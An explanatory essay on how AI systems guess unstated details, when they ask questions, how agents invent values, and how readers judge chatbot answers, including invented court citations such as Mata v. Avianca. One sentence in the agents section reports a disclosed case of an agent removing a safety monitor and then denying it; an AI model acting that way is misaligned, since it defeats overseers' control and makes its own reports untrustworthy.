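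日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), an article on a Japanese news site, describes a new section on memory and other context, under which the model should carry over preferences and corrections from earlier conversations so that users don't have to repeat them. It should also distinguish what the user said from what it inferred. This matters for the Giants sample because if a user once asked for the score of a San Francisco game and the model saved "Giants fan" to its memory, every later answer about the Giants would rest on a guess that looks like something the user said.

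The article also describes a sample in which a user who had earlier asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse now wants a lava cake. Ordering it straight away and refusing are both violations. The approved reply asks whether this is a deliberate exception or whether the user would like to wait before deciding. A wrong guess would do so little harm that this alone might favour ordering the cake, but the user had asked for an obstacle to impulse orders, and the question provides one.

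Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new samples have obvious answers, so they teach little about difficult cases. The older pair about Rochester and the Giants teaches more about these, because two similar questions get different treatment and the reader has to work out why.

### How often models guess what developers leave out

A person chatting with a model can correct a bad guess in the next message. A developer who builds a product on the model writes its instructions, the prompt, in advance, and the same prompt has to work in thousands of conversations. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) give the example of a travel adviser whose prompt asks for a friendly tone and forbids it to handle bookings, but does not mention visas or the weather. If a customer asks for a week in China in July, the adviser may or may not warn about either.

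Yang and colleagues measured how often models meet such unstated requirements. For each of three tasks (giving travel advice, explaining code and writing product descriptions), they compiled 20 plausible requirements. Every prompt stated ten and omitted the other ten, so the researchers could compare how often a model met the same requirement with and without being told. Simple scripts checked the outputs where possible, and a language model judged the rest, agreeing with people 95.6% of the time.

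Omitting a requirement made models less likely to meet it, by 22.6% on average and by up to 93.1%. But in 41.1% of cases, the model met the unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. This figure is closer to the share of cases in which the developer could safely have left the requirement out than to the rate at which models guessed right, because it excludes requirements that a model met in, for example, nine answers out of ten.

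Requirements about format were the easiest to guess, with 70.7% of cases passing the 98% mark, compared with 22.9% for conditional requirements, which apply only in certain situations. Some of the hardest requirements to guess are also among the most harmful to miss. Leaving out a visa reminder, which matters only for trips abroad, may cause a traveller to lose the whole trip, whereas leaving out a summary at the top of the itinerary does little harm.

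The share may overstate how well models guess what a particular developer wants. GPT-4o drafted the requirements, partly by extracting them from real prompts, and the human annotators only selected the ones they found important. Models may do better on requirements that another model would suggest than on a shop's unusual rule about refunds. A model can also meet a requirement without inferring anything about the developer. For example, if it opens every answer with a summary, it will satisfy developers who want summaries.

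A model's behaviour can change with each version. Yang and colleagues compared three releases of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3. Results usually stayed stable or improved after an update, but they got worse in 22.9% of cases. In 5.9% of cases involving unstated requirements, results fell by more than 20%, almost twice the share for stated ones. Between its May and August 2024 releases, GPT-4o became 48% less likely to write text that readers can skim and 14% less likely to mention customer support. A developer who relied on either behaviour would have had a worse product even with the same prompt.

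Stating every requirement is only a partial solution, because accuracy on the stated requirements fell by as much as 19% as prompts grew longer. Software that tests different prompts against the requirements worked better, raising accuracy by 4.8% on average. One method, which selects which requirements to state, could also shorten prompts by 43%. But a prompt shortened this way depends on the model's current behavior, so the developer has to repeat the tests after every model update.

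All of these models are at least a year old, and newer ones probably guess more requirements and follow longer lists. The stronger model in the study, o3-mini, passed the 98% mark about a fifth more often than Llama 3.3. Developers still need to test even models that guess better, because they can't rely on behavior that nobody checks.

### Whether models ask when they should

Yang and colleagues scored finished answers, so their experiment does not show whether a model likely to guess wrong would have asked for clarification if given the chance. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) reviews earlier studies of this question. One found that chatbots responded to underspecified questions in ways that included hedging, refusing and asking for clarification. Another introduced AmbiEnt, a test of whether models understand ambiguous statements, which was difficult for the best models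 of the time. If a model detects only one meaning in a request, a rule to ask when in doubt gives it no reason to ask about the others.

In the missing-chart test, OpenAI's o3 usually answered when it should have asked for the chart, which a user could easily have uploaded. GPT-5 made this mistake far less often, which suggests developers can correct much of the problem.

Published rules are an uncertain guide to what models do. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models against the guidelines of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, using language models as judges, and found significant and consistent discrepancies between the guidelines and the models' behaviour. The audit covers the guidelines as a whole, so its overall result may not reflect how well models handle clarifying questions. OpenAI explains in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it usually writes the Spec to describe behaviour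 up to three months ahead of its current models. It adds that even a capable model needs defaults, partly because the model has access only to the current interaction and rarely has information about what the user will do with the answer.

### Prompts that grow before the picture appears

A request for "a poster for our school's summer fair" does not mention the weather, the colour of the bunting or the number of children, but an image generator has to show something for each.

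Some image services handle this by having a language model expand the prompt first. OpenAI's DALL-E 3, released in 2023, did this, and developers using its API received the rewritten prompt along with the picture. There is some evidence that rewriting also helps with text. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* cites work by Sarkar and colleagues in which a system rewrote users' instructions to fill in what they had left out, and the model's responses improved. If users can see the rewritten prompt, they can also see what the system assumed. If the service hides it, a teacher who gets a poster full of balloons can't tell whether the balloons came from the rewriting or from the image model, and won't know what to change.

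Guessing most visual details does little harm, because the teacher sees the result at once and can ask for another version. Offering four posters is often better than asking four questions, since people may find it easier to choose a style than to describe one. But the poster needs a date. If the generator adds "Saturday 12 June" because posters usually have dates, the teacher might check the colours and miss the invented date. The generator should choose the bunting itself and either ask for the date or leave a space for it.

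The same reasoning applies when a picture is supposed to show something real. The prompt "A photo of our shop for the website" leaves out what the shop looks like, and expanding the prompt can't supply that. An invented shopfront would almost certainly be wrong, and customers would rely on it to find the real one. The generator should ask for a photograph.

### Agents and invented values

A user can usually read a chatbot's guess before acting on it, but an agent may act on its guess before the user sees it. For this reason, OpenAI argues that ambiguity does more harm as models grow more capable and work with less supervision.

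In September 2025, OpenAI added rules for agents to the Model Spec, comparing an agent to a consultant working under an agreed description of the job. The agent and the user should settle in advance which tasks the agent may take on, how much time, money or data it may use, and when it has to stop and ask. The agent must stay within these limits, even if exceeding them would seem to benefit the user.

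In one sample, a user asks for a business trip to London from 15 to 18 March and tells the agent to book everything through a saved travel account. The approved reply lists what the agent plans to do and asks for approval once, before booking anything. The plan includes non-stop flights and a total budget of $4,000, neither of which the user mentioned. The agent guessed both, but the user sees them before the agent spends any money.

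An agent can also reduce the loss from a wrong guess. When a user asks an agent to delete old promotional emails and unsubscribe from unread newsletters, the agent in the approved reply suggests archiving the emails instead and offers to show a list of the newsletters first. The agent is still just as likely to misjudge which emails the user wants to keep, but the user can find a wrongly archived email by searching the archive, whereas a deleted one would be permanently lost.

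The October 2026 revision lets users explicitly override the rule on side effects, such as spending money or deleting files. Previously, nobody outside OpenAI could override it. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though he reports an assessment by Claude Opus that it makes no practical difference. According to 日本時事新聞, the new text requires explicit and specific permission for side effects that would burden the user much more than the request naturally implies. An agent told to "sort out the hotel" would therefore probably need permission before paying a large cancellation fee.

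Structured forms make invented values harder to notice. The October 2025 Model Spec suggests keeping the agreed limits in a record with fields such as "max_cost" and "latest_time". If the user never set a budget, an agent could leave "max_cost" empty, report that it is missing, or enter $4,000. If it entered $4,000, a second agent receiving the record couldn't tell whether the user or the first agent chose the figure. Recording where each value came from would solve this, and would extend the Spec's distinction between what users say and what models infer to the records that agents pass on.

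Suppose an agent is filling in a delivery form that requires a phone number the customer has not given. A language model can easily generate ten plausible digits, and the form will accept them if it checks only the format. The courier's messages then go to a stranger, and the customer misses the delivery. An error message would have delayed the order by a few minutes. An invented number often leads to a large loss because the mistake is discovered so late.

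An example about MD5 hashes shows that an invented value can look valid. An MD5 hash is a 32-character code that a computer calculates from a piece of text. The hash of "hello" appears all over the web, so a model may have memorised it, but the hash of "gremlin" is much rarer. For "gremlin", OpenAI approves a reply that recommends using a tool to calculate the hash and rejects one that gives the hash of "hello". The rejected answer has the right length and the right kind of characters, so a program that checked only the format would accept it.

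When a name is missing, an agent should not invent one such as "Michael". If a person will review the draft, the agent can write "[Husband's Name]" and the person will replace it. If a program will send 5,000 letters overnight, the agent should stop and report the missing name, because the program would print the placeholder.

Stating assumptions helps only if the agent reports them accurately. Constantin mentions a case that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026, in which an agent took out a safety monitor and, when the matter came up, denied it. An automatic software log would be more reliable than the agent's own account.

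### The case against frequent questions

Questions are safer than guesses only if they are rare enough for users to take them seriously. The Model Spec warns that people who have to confirm trivial actions may start confirming everything out of habit. Suppose the agent asks the woman with two Morgans, "Pay $400 to Morgan Lee?" If she reads such questions carefully only 30% of the time and otherwise clicks "yes", the expected cost is $1 + 0.05 × 0.7 × $400 = $15, not much better than the $20 expected cost of paying without asking. "Which Morgan, Lee or Price?" works better because she can't answer it with an automatic "yes".

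Asking questions also takes time. Suppose a task has 20 unstated details and the agent has a 90% chance of guessing each one correctly. At 2 minutes each, asking about all of them takes 40 minutes. If the agent lists its 20 assumptions instead, the user spends 2 minutes reading the list and, on average, another 2 minutes correcting two mistakes. Guessing silently takes no time at first, but if the guesses are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is only 12%. An agent can combine these methods by asking about the few details where a mistake would do the most harm and listing its assumptions about the others. OpenAI similarly says that an agreement with an agent should settle "the most consequential uncertainties" and prevent unnecessary interactions.

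OpenAI's release notes contain some evidence that interruptions annoy users. In January 2026, the company reduced one model's thinking time because it had observed that users prefer faster responses. In March, it responded to user feedback by reducing unnecessary caveats and dead ends in another model's answers, and later that month it cut back on phrases such as "If you want…". The notes include no measurements, and they concern delays and wording more than clarifying questions. Users can also judge the time they lose to a question more easily than the harm it prevents, so their complaints are likely to favour guessing.

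A model can also let users correct its assumptions without making them wait. GPT-5.4 Thinking, which OpenAI released in March 2026, can show a plan at the start of a long task and let the user redirect it while it works. If the plan is correct, the user only has to read it. This suits a research report, which the user can still change halfway through. It wouldn't protect a user who was away while an agent made payments.

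## How readers judge additions, and how products set expectations

A user can correct a chatbot's guess only after noticing and doubting it. A manager who reads "I've assumed you mean the 18th" knows what to check, but most additions are not flagged. Readers then have to judge from the wording which details are doubtful, and in experiments they do this badly. Designers try to help them with hedges, settings, citations and warnings.

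### Judging an answer by its wording

People judge an unfamiliar source by who wrote it, whether the writer seems careful, and whether it fits what they already know. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus surveys such strategies and argues that chatbots present a new challenge. One reason is that clumsy prose often reveals a careless writer, but a chatbot describes a real court ruling and an invented one in equally polished sentences.

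Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well readers can judge from a model's explanation whether its answer is right. They asked GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o exam or trivia questions and calculated each model's confidence from its token probabilities. Across the experiments, 301 people in the United States read the models' answers and explanations, without the confidence figures, and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

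The models' own confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78, where 0.5 is guessing. The readers' estimates scored only 0.59 to 0.60, so readers were missing most of the usable information in the models' confidence.

Readers of the multiple-choice answers were also overconfident. Steyvers and colleagues measured this with expected calibration error, which sorts N answers into groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

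error = Σ (answers in group / N) · |average confidence − share correct|

If readers give a group of answers a 90% chance of being right and only 60% are, the gap for that group is 30 points. The researchers picked questions across the whole range of model confidence, so the models answered only 50% to 63% of them correctly. With easier questions, the same level of trust would have been closer to the models' actual accuracy.

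In a further experiment, the researchers varied the wording and length of the explanations. Readers trusted answers least when the model said "I am not sure", more when it said "I am somewhat sure", and most when it said "I am sure". They also trusted long explanations more than short ones, but the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the model gave only its answer and a statement of confidence. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words, compared with nine for the short ones. A chatbot that adds reasons to a guess can therefore make readers trust it more without helping them judge whether it is right.

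The researchers then looked only at responses in which the hedge happened to match the model's confidence. Readers of these responses were better calibrated and better at spotting errors, but they did no better on the multiple-choice questions, where they also had to pick an answer themselves. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps most when readers can look it up or leave the question open, and the experiment allowed neither.

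### Friendly chatbots and false health advice

Tone also affects trust. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar with 477 people who thought they were helping to test a new health assistant. Each person chose a question from a prepared set, and the chatbot replied with false information in either a highly conversational style or a plainer one. People found the conversational version more credible, even when the claim was absurd, such as that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy.

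Liao and Sundar also tried several ways of prompting people to check replies. Some participants saw a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect. Others had a button that checked whether evidence supported the reply, and some of them were required to click it. A final group had neither. The icon alone did not reduce trust, which fell only among people who clicked a button. When clicking was optional, nearly half did it.

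People who choose to press the optional button may be more suspicious to begin with, which makes the button's own effect hard to separate. Because the chatbot always gave false information, any loss of trust counted as an improvement. This design could not test whether the button leaves people's trust in true answers intact, as a good checking tool should.

In another experiment, people using chatbots for search kept relying on wrong answers even when they had fact-checking tools. Some participants checked every time, while others never did. A warm tone also made people more likely to agree with incorrect answers. A checking tool that users must choose to click therefore tends to miss those who trust the chatbot most.

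The look of the page seems to matter less. In one study, participants found the same kind of text about equally credible in different interfaces, including one modelled on Wikipedia. They rated text by a language model as clearer and more engaging than text by people, but no more or less trustworthy.

### Hedges in the right place

Language models seldom hedge unless asked. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews research in which models favored helpfulness and decisiveness over expressing uncertainty. When researchers asked models how confident they were in their explanations, their stated confidence averaged 94%, regardless of the explanations' quality. Models were also less likely to explain probabilities when a situation was more severe or the user sounded anxious, though readers may need those explanations most then.

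Hedges help only if they appear beside the errors. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, studied this with a puzzle. A person tells an AI which pieces to place, but only the person sees the target pattern, and only the AI sees the 24 available pieces, many of which look alike. An instruction such as "the pink spiral piece" may fit two pieces. The AI often placed one and repeated the person's vague description, which gave no hint of a problem. GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on 3.5% of instructions and GPT-5 on 16.7%.

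The researchers showed recorded exchanges to 210 people and asked whether they would accept the AI's move. People who saw only the original message accepted 78% of the wrong moves and could not tell wrong moves from correct ones (AUC 0.50). Another version of the message described the chosen piece precisely and added an expression of doubt whenever the move was wrong. With this version, people accepted 36% of the wrong moves and 74% of the correct ones. If half of all moves were wrong, about a third of the moves they accepted would still be wrong, compared with about half for people who can't tell the difference.

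That was a best case, because the researchers knew which moves were wrong and placed every hedge accordingly. A real system has to rely on its own uncertainty. When Poelitz and colleagues placed the hedges using the AI's stated beliefs, people deferred to the hedges without making better decisions, and the hedges could do more harm than good. The AI's uncertainty identified errors only slightly better than chance, with an AUC of about 0.55.

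The models recognised some kinds of ambiguity better than others. Their stated uncertainty rose when the instruction was vague, but it barely changed when look-alike pieces were added, even though the error rate rose from 19% to 50%. A hedge based on stated uncertainty would therefore often be missing where two pieces were easy to confuse. The participants judged recordings rather than working with the AI, and someone working with it live might have asked more questions or lost patience sooner.

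### Invented cases in court

Court filings are a good place to see the consequences of misplaced trust, because opponents look up the citations and judges publish their findings. Damien Charlotin, who teaches AI and law at HEC Paris, collects these decisions in a database called *AI Hallucination Cases*. He generally includes a decision only if the court or tribunal found or implied that a party relied on invented material, but he makes exceptions for some decisions where AI use was alleged but not confirmed. Most of the cases in the database involve fake citations.

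The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content* reported 129 cases in May 2025. Charlotin had identified 1,352 by April 2026 and 2,184 by 10 October, of which 1,492 were in the United States, according to Vaquill (2026). The total grew 17-fold in about 17 months. Some of that growth may reflect judges looking harder, and the count omits fakes that nobody noticed. It also can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI.

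Counts for Britain depend on similar choices. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 cases in 2026 affected by undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools. Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) reached 100 by including suspected cases.

The best-known decision is *Mata v. Avianca*, from a federal court in New York in June 2023. Roberto Mata had sued the airline Avianca, saying that a serving cart injured his knee on a flight, and Avianca replied that he had sued too late. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT to look for rulings that would allow the claim to proceed. The filing cited several rulings that did not exist, including one called *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find the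 rulings.

Schwartz had asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case. It replied that it was and that he could find it in the standard legal databases. When the judge, Kevin Castel, ordered Mata's lawyers to produce the rulings, they filed text that ChatGPT had generated. Castel described part of the legal analysis in *Varghese* as gibberish. He fined Schwartz, his firm and the colleague who had signed the filing a total of $5,000, and ordered them to write to Mata and to every judge named as an author of an invented opinion. He wrote that things would have looked quite different if the lawyers had admitted what they had done soon after Avianca raised the problem. He also dismissed Mata's claim because it was filed too late.

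Schwartz tried to check the citation, but he asked the same system that had produced it. A model that generates *Varghese* as a plausible case name is also likely to generate "yes" when asked whether the case exists. Searching a legal database would have been a real test, because a database returns only rulings it already contains.

AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a judge who fined a lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course. The judge wrote that ignorance of the risks was no longer an excuse, but still granted part of the lawyer's motion. Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers win despite the invented material because they are right on the merits. Other courts have been harsher. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge removed a California lawyer from a Massachusetts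 insurance case over fictitious citations in three filings, and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs.

People do not always check their work properly, even after being caught. *NCOSE Lawyers Got Caught Citing Fake Cases* (Masnick, 2026) describes how lawyers for an American campaign group filed a corrected brief after fake cases were discovered, and the corrected brief contained more of them.

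Invented citations do much harm that fines don't account for. Judge Linda Kevins of New York told lawyers in January 2026 that they waste the court's and the opposing party's time and money. An invented case takes seconds to generate, but an opponent may have to search several databases before concluding that it doesn't exist. Kevins added that fake cases could harm the reputations of the judges falsely named as their authors.

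People can also pick up an invented legal case without deciding to use a chatbot. Ravinder Dhillon, a senior prosecutor in England, cited one to the High Court in 2026. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes the Guardian's understanding that it came from an AI response that appeared during an internet search. Two High Court judges called her explanation unsatisfactory. Someone scanning search results may expect links to existing pages, so an invented answer at the top can seem more credible because of the real links below it.

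### What temperature can change

Some products let users or developers adjust the system before it answers. The best-known setting is temperature, which people often describe as a dial that runs from factual to creative. It is really a way of spreading or concentrating the odds of each token. For two tokens a and b with scores z,

p(a) / p(b) = exp((z_a − z_b) / T)

If a has a higher score than b, this ratio is above 1 at every temperature, so changing the temperature can change the size of a's lead but cannot put b ahead.

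Suppose a model is completing "The capital of Myanmar is". The government moved the capital from Yangon to Naypyidaw in the mid-2000s, but a great deal of older text still names Yangon. With invented scores, and treating each name as one token, the odds would be:

| Word | Score | T = 2 | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yangon (wrong) | 3 | 51% | 67% | 87% | 99.3% |
| Naypyidaw (right) | 2 | 31% | 24% | 12% | 0.7% |
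| Mandalay (wrong) | 1 | 19% | 9% | 2% | under 0.01% |

Because Naypyidaw, the correct answer, doesn't have the top score, a user who lowers the temperature to get a more factual answer nearly eliminates it. If it did have the top score, the same change would make the model answer correctly almost every time. Low temperature suits tasks where the highest-scoring answer is usually correct, such as copying a date from a contract. That probably explains why He and colleagues saw more wrong answers as the temperature rose.

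Low temperature also hides disagreement between repeated answers. At T = 1, a user who asks five times has only a 13% chance of getting "Yangon" every time, so the changing answers would probably reveal a problem. At T = 0.2, the chance is 97%, even though the model has not learned anything more. A safeguard that compares repeated answers, like the one Kalai and colleagues tested, therefore needs enough randomness for the answers to differ.

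### Modes and instructions

Most people never see the temperature setting, and designers have tried giving them named modes instead. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat offered a choice of Creative, Balanced and Precise. Microsoft later renamed the product Copilot and dropped the three modes.

A mode lets a user express a preference without knowing about the instructions, model or settings it may change. But it applies to a whole conversation, and the novelist who wants a chapter about the Great Fire followed by a historical note needs invention for the first and fact for the second. Mode names can also mislead, because a precise answer can still be false. An invented figure of $40,000 is more precise than "the message gives no figure". Once somebody copies the answer into an email, the recipient can't see which mode produced it.

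Users can write more specific instructions. "Use only this text" identifies the model's source, and "invent freely" indicates that the user doesn't expect the truth. Such instructions have large but unreliable effects. The line Moon added to the instructions made small models abstain far more often, but they still didn't follow the stated confidence target. Gemini 3 Pro still made some unsupported claims in Google's Grounding test, which calls for answers based on a supplied document.

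An instruction about tone can also change the content. Steyvers and colleagues give an example in which two carts collide and stick together, and GPT-3.5 correctly answers that they then have the same velocity. The model had the correct answer in every version, but it invented reasons to suit the confidence requested. When the researchers told it to sound unsure, it explained that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together. When they told it to sound sure and be brief, it said that velocity is conserved in collisions, which is false because momentum is conserved and velocity generally isn't.

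The danger of telling a model to write freely depends on who will read the result. Bot Mutiny describes an English assault case in which a police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a mother and asked for a victim personal statement, in which victims or their relatives describe the harm they suffered. The officer asked for "the most tear-jerking" statement possible, to get the highest sentence. That request would be reasonable for a novel, but a judge reads such a statement as the mother's own account, and neither she nor the judge had agreed to any embellishment. The Court of Appeal left the four-year sentence in place but condemned this way of preparing a statement, and the police removed the officer from frontline duty.

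### Grounded tools and their citations

A grounded tool goes further than an instruction by using retrieval-augmented generation to answer from a collection of documents. It usually adds citations that the reader can check.

The quality of the documents a chatbot draws on strongly affects how often it hallucinates. Researchers tested chatbots on questions about cancer, giving some a cancer information service's material, some Google search results, and some no documents. The odds of a hallucination were 9.4 times as high with Google as with the information service, and 16.1 times as high with no documents. If the chatbot using the information service hallucinated in 2% of answers, the rates would be about 16% with Google and 25% with no documents. The real figures are uncertain because the second ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 3.7 to 50, and the test used older models, GPT-3.5 and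 GPT-4.

The drawback was that the grounded chatbots answered only 36% to 81% of questions, while the ordinary ones answered all of them. When a question fell outside the information service's material, the chatbots that relied on it did not answer. Those using Google answered 52% of such questions with GPT-4 and 71% with GPT-3.5. A frightened patient may find it a nuisance to get no answer from a chatbot, but then also has a reason to phone a nurse.

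Citations can be wrong even when the tool has a good library. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research by Varun Magesh and colleagues, who found that grounded legal research tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. The researchers counted both answers that got the law wrong and answers whose citations did not support them. A tool can find a real ruling about tenants' deposits and cite it for a deadline that the ruling never mentions. It can also describe the losing side's argument as the court's decision. In both cases the link works, and a reader who clicks it and sees the right kind of document may stop checking.

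Aljamaan and Malki (2024), in *Reference Hallucination Score for Medical Artificial Intelligence Chatbots*, found a related pattern in medical references. They gave six chatbots the same ten prompts, asked for ten references each time, and scored the references for wrong bibliographic details and irrelevance, with higher scores being worse. Elicit and SciSpace, which search research papers, scored 1. Perplexity, a search chatbot, scored 7. Bing scored 11, the same as ChatGPT 3.5, even though Bing could search the web. Google's Bard produced no references.

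Of the 500 references, 33.8% had a faulty title and 61.6% were not relevant to the prompt. Software can check a title automatically, but judging relevance requires reading at least part of the article. These products have changed a great deal since 2024, but relevance is probably still harder to check than a title. UNC Law Library mentions a new state court rule requiring verification that the authorities cited in filings "exist and are accurately cited". Checking that a citation is accurate takes longer than checking that the authority exists, and a tool that supplies real links helps mainly with checking existence.

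Better tools could make claims quicker to check by quoting the passage that is supposed to support each one. The reader could then compare two sentences instead of searching a 40-page judgment. A quotation can still mislead if the next paragraph of the judgment reverses it, so someone preparing a court filing has to read the surrounding text, though the quotation alone is probably enough for a casual argument.

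### Labels, warnings and watermarks

*U-Lens* (2026) reviews ways of marking uncertainty inside a long answer, including numbers, graphics and words. Designers can also label claims by where they came from. For the late traveller's message, a summary might read:

- *From her message:* She is running late and will send the budget tonight.
- *Inferred:* Her train was delayed.
- *Checked:* The train operator's website shows a 25-minute delay.
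- *Not given:* The size of the budget.

The labels distinguish her words from inferences, as the five tiers for clinical notes also try to do. They also provide a place to note the missing budget, so the summary looks complete without a figure.

But if the same model writes the claim and the label, it can get both wrong. Take "From her message: the budget is $40,000". If that label were false, it would be worse than no label, because it discourages checking. Software can prevent some of these errors by allowing the "from her message" label only on text it can match to the source. A "checked" label should include what was checked and against what. Otherwise, ChatGPT's assurance that *Varghese* was real would have qualified.

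Most chatbots carry a general warning that they can make mistakes. An early version of Bing Chat displayed a warning to "double check the facts before making decisions", which Prospect considered good advice for anything online but a weak endorsement of the product. Such a warning can remind new users that errors happen, but it can't help them find one because it appears under every answer, right or wrong.

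Following the advice to check every answer also takes a lot of time. Suppose 5% of a chatbot's answers are wrong and checking each answer takes three minutes. A user who checks 100 answers spends five hours to find five errors, or an hour per error. If the chatbot flags ten of those answers, including three of the five wrong ones, checking only the flagged answers takes half an hour, or ten minutes per error. The user misses the other two errors, and may trust those answers more than if the chatbot had flagged nothing.

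Studies have found mixed results on whether general warnings help. Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) showed 419 people genuine answers and answers with minor or major hallucinations, with or without a warning about possible inaccuracies. The warning helped people detect the hallucinations without making genuine answers seem much less true. In Liao and Sundar's experiment, a warning icon was not enough. The results may differ because Nahar and colleagues asked participants to rate accuracy, so they were already looking for mistakes, while Liao and Sundar's participants thought they were trying out a health assistant. Everyday use is more like trying out an assistant, and a warning that people have seen hundreds of times is easy to ignore.

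People often share pictures without the original caption, so pictures need labels that stay with the file. A standard called C2PA attaches a signed record of how a camera or program made and edited the image. If someone changes the picture without updating the record, the signature no longer matches. Another approach hides a watermark in the pixels. Google designed its version, SynthID, to survive ordinary cropping and compression.

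When a senator displayed an enhanced frame of the Minneapolis shooting, such a label could have told the senator's staff that software had altered it. But a screenshot discards the signed record, many websites remove it from uploaded pictures, and a watermark helps only if someone runs the right detector. An image without a label might therefore be an untouched photograph or an altered one that has lost its record. Even an intact label usually applies to the whole picture. It can show that someone used an AI tool to sharpen a face, but not which features the camera recorded and which the software added.
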